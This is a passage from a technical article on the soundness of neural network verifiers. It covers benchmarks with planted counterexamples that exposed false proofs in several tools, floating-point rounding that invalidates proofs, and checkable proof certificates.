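They generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of them, picked a nearby input as the planted counterexample. Each number in the counterexample differs from the original by 98% to 100% of the permitted change ε, so the counterexample lies near a corner of the permitted region. They then trained the network with two conflicting aims, to give the counterexample a wrong label and to keep the right label for every altered input that an attack could find.

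Two details made this possible. The training stopped widening the wrong label's score lead once it reached 0.01, because a larger lead made the fault easier to find. It also reused the attack results from the last 300 rounds, so that the network would still resist earlier attacks as it learned to resist new ones.

The resulting faults are tiny. On one network with ε = 0.5, the distance from the planted input to the nearest correctly labelled one averaged 0.00026. Zhou and colleagues kept only counterexamples that survived both an attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a standard combination of several attacks. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs each. The rest of the benchmark consists of instances without a planted fault, so a developer can't assume every property is false.

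The benchmark exposed false proofs from three well-known tools:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | α,β-CROWN 1, NeuralSAT 1 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9, NeuralSAT 9 |
| Tanh | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |
| Two vision transformers | 20 | Marabou (2023 version) 19 |

The numbers for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for neuron splitting. With input splitting, both made fewer mistakes on the second network: α,β-CROWN made six and NeuralSAT made three. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supports the vision transformers.

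The tools that failed on average pooling share the auto_LiRPA library, which contained the bug. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. The library handled every window as if it moved by its own width, without overlap, but the windows in these networks did overlap. For example, if a window of three values moves one step at a time, a value in the middle contributes to three averages instead of one. The library therefore computed bounds for a different network. The developers have fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

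Another practical advantage of ordinary ReLU networks is that no tool gave a false proof on any network with only fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. The mistakes all involved operations that came later or that fewer people use, including average pooling, which is linear and poses no mathematical difficulty. A tool's list of supported layers is therefore a poor guide to how well its developers have tested each one.

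The shared library also weakens the usual safeguard of running two verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same wrong answer. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA too, so a user who wants independent confirmation should choose a tool with different bounding code, such as PyRAT.

SoundnessBench has since become part of the competition. Every property in the 2025 version was false, as Kaulen and colleagues report, so any proof probably resulted from a bug. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties.

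| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalized | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

α,β-CROWN's team created the benchmark, and its tool found the most counterexamples, but a single penalty put it behind Vibecheck. SuperSimple's attack found none of the hidden faults. That fits their design, although n2v's attack found 14.

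The result is good evidence that the basic parts of Vibecheck work. However, the two networks in the 2026 version of the benchmark contain only fully connected layers, convolutions, ReLUs and residual connections. They don't include average pooling, tanh or attention, which accounted for all the bugs found with the original version.

### When the deployed program rounds

Even a correct proof about exact real numbers may fail in the deployed program. A simple example is SoftSign, an activation that sometimes replaces more expensive sigmoid functions:

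softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, this function never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. At x = 15, a program returns 15/16, or 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the true value is about 0.00000001 higher, but the program returns a lower value, 0.93749994.

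The error starts when the program rounds the denominator. Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart. The exact denominator, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it up to 16.00000381. Dividing by this larger number gives 0.93749996, which the program rounds to 0.93749994.

A verifier that reasons about real numbers would prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the program would still break the property. Allowing a drop of 0.000001 solves the problem here, because rounding in these two operations can't cause a larger one. For a whole network, an engineer would have to bound the total rounding error and then prove the property with at least that much margin.

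Such a limit is hard to state for an ONNX file because the error depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Fast convolution methods rearrange sums differently, so the same network can produce different outputs on different systems. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which these differences were large enough to invalidate many of the verifiers' proofs.

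An alternative is to verify the program itself. General software verifiers already analyze C code with its actual number types, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. The examples range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The team knew the right answers from exhaustive testing or from how they built the examples, and they ran each tool with the settings its developers had chosen for a competition.

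On average, the tools answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also lacked full support for the standard mathematical library, which contains functions such as tanh. Giving them explicit code for these functions hardly helped.

The results have improved since 2023, partly because developers had an earlier version of the benchmark to work on. For now, engineers have to choose between verifiers that handle large but idealised networks and software verifiers that handle the real code, but only in small pieces.

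Some network verifiers take rounding into account. PyRAT's developers claim that its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they don't claim this for GPUs. alabsystems' *ny*, an early-stage open-source verifier, attaches guaranteed error limits to the calculations that decide its answer, and reruns the network on every counterexample before reporting it. It also uses no outside solver, which would avoid the kind of problem Marabou apparently had with Gurobi.

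A verifier can control its own rounding and compute safe bounds for the ideal network, yet still miss the drop in SoftSign, which comes from the network's rounding. The proof has to include the rounding steps of the deployed program or leave enough margin for them.

### Proofs that another program can check

Certificates like Marabou's reduce the amount of code that users have to trust. The toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) shows what one contains. Suppose that the verifier claims y can never reach 0.4. Its proof has two branches:

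- For x ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive, so y = 0. This contradicts y ≥ 0.4.
- For x ≥ 0, both are active, so y + x = 0. But y ≥ 0.4 and x ≥ 0 together give y + x ≥ 0.4.

A checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that each contradiction follows from adding up the listed equations and inequalities. It doesn't have to repeat the verifier's search, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions, even if the verifier is large and rounds its numbers.

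The checker could contain bugs as well. To address this, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This gives the proofs a stronger guarantee than an ordinary checking program would, and makes them easier to use inside larger computer-checked proofs.

NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs, and the competition's organizers want to eventually require proofs for "unsat" answers. Such a rule would settle the doubt about ACT's 200 answers without anyone having to find a counterexample. It would also make AI-written verifiers easier to trust, because users could check each result instead of reading the code.

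Certificates can't fix every problem described here. Marabou doesn't offer them for sigmoid or tanh. A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program. The checker has to derive its equations from the network file, independently of the verifier. If it took them from a verifier that had misread an average pooling layer, it would confirm a valid proof about the wrong network.
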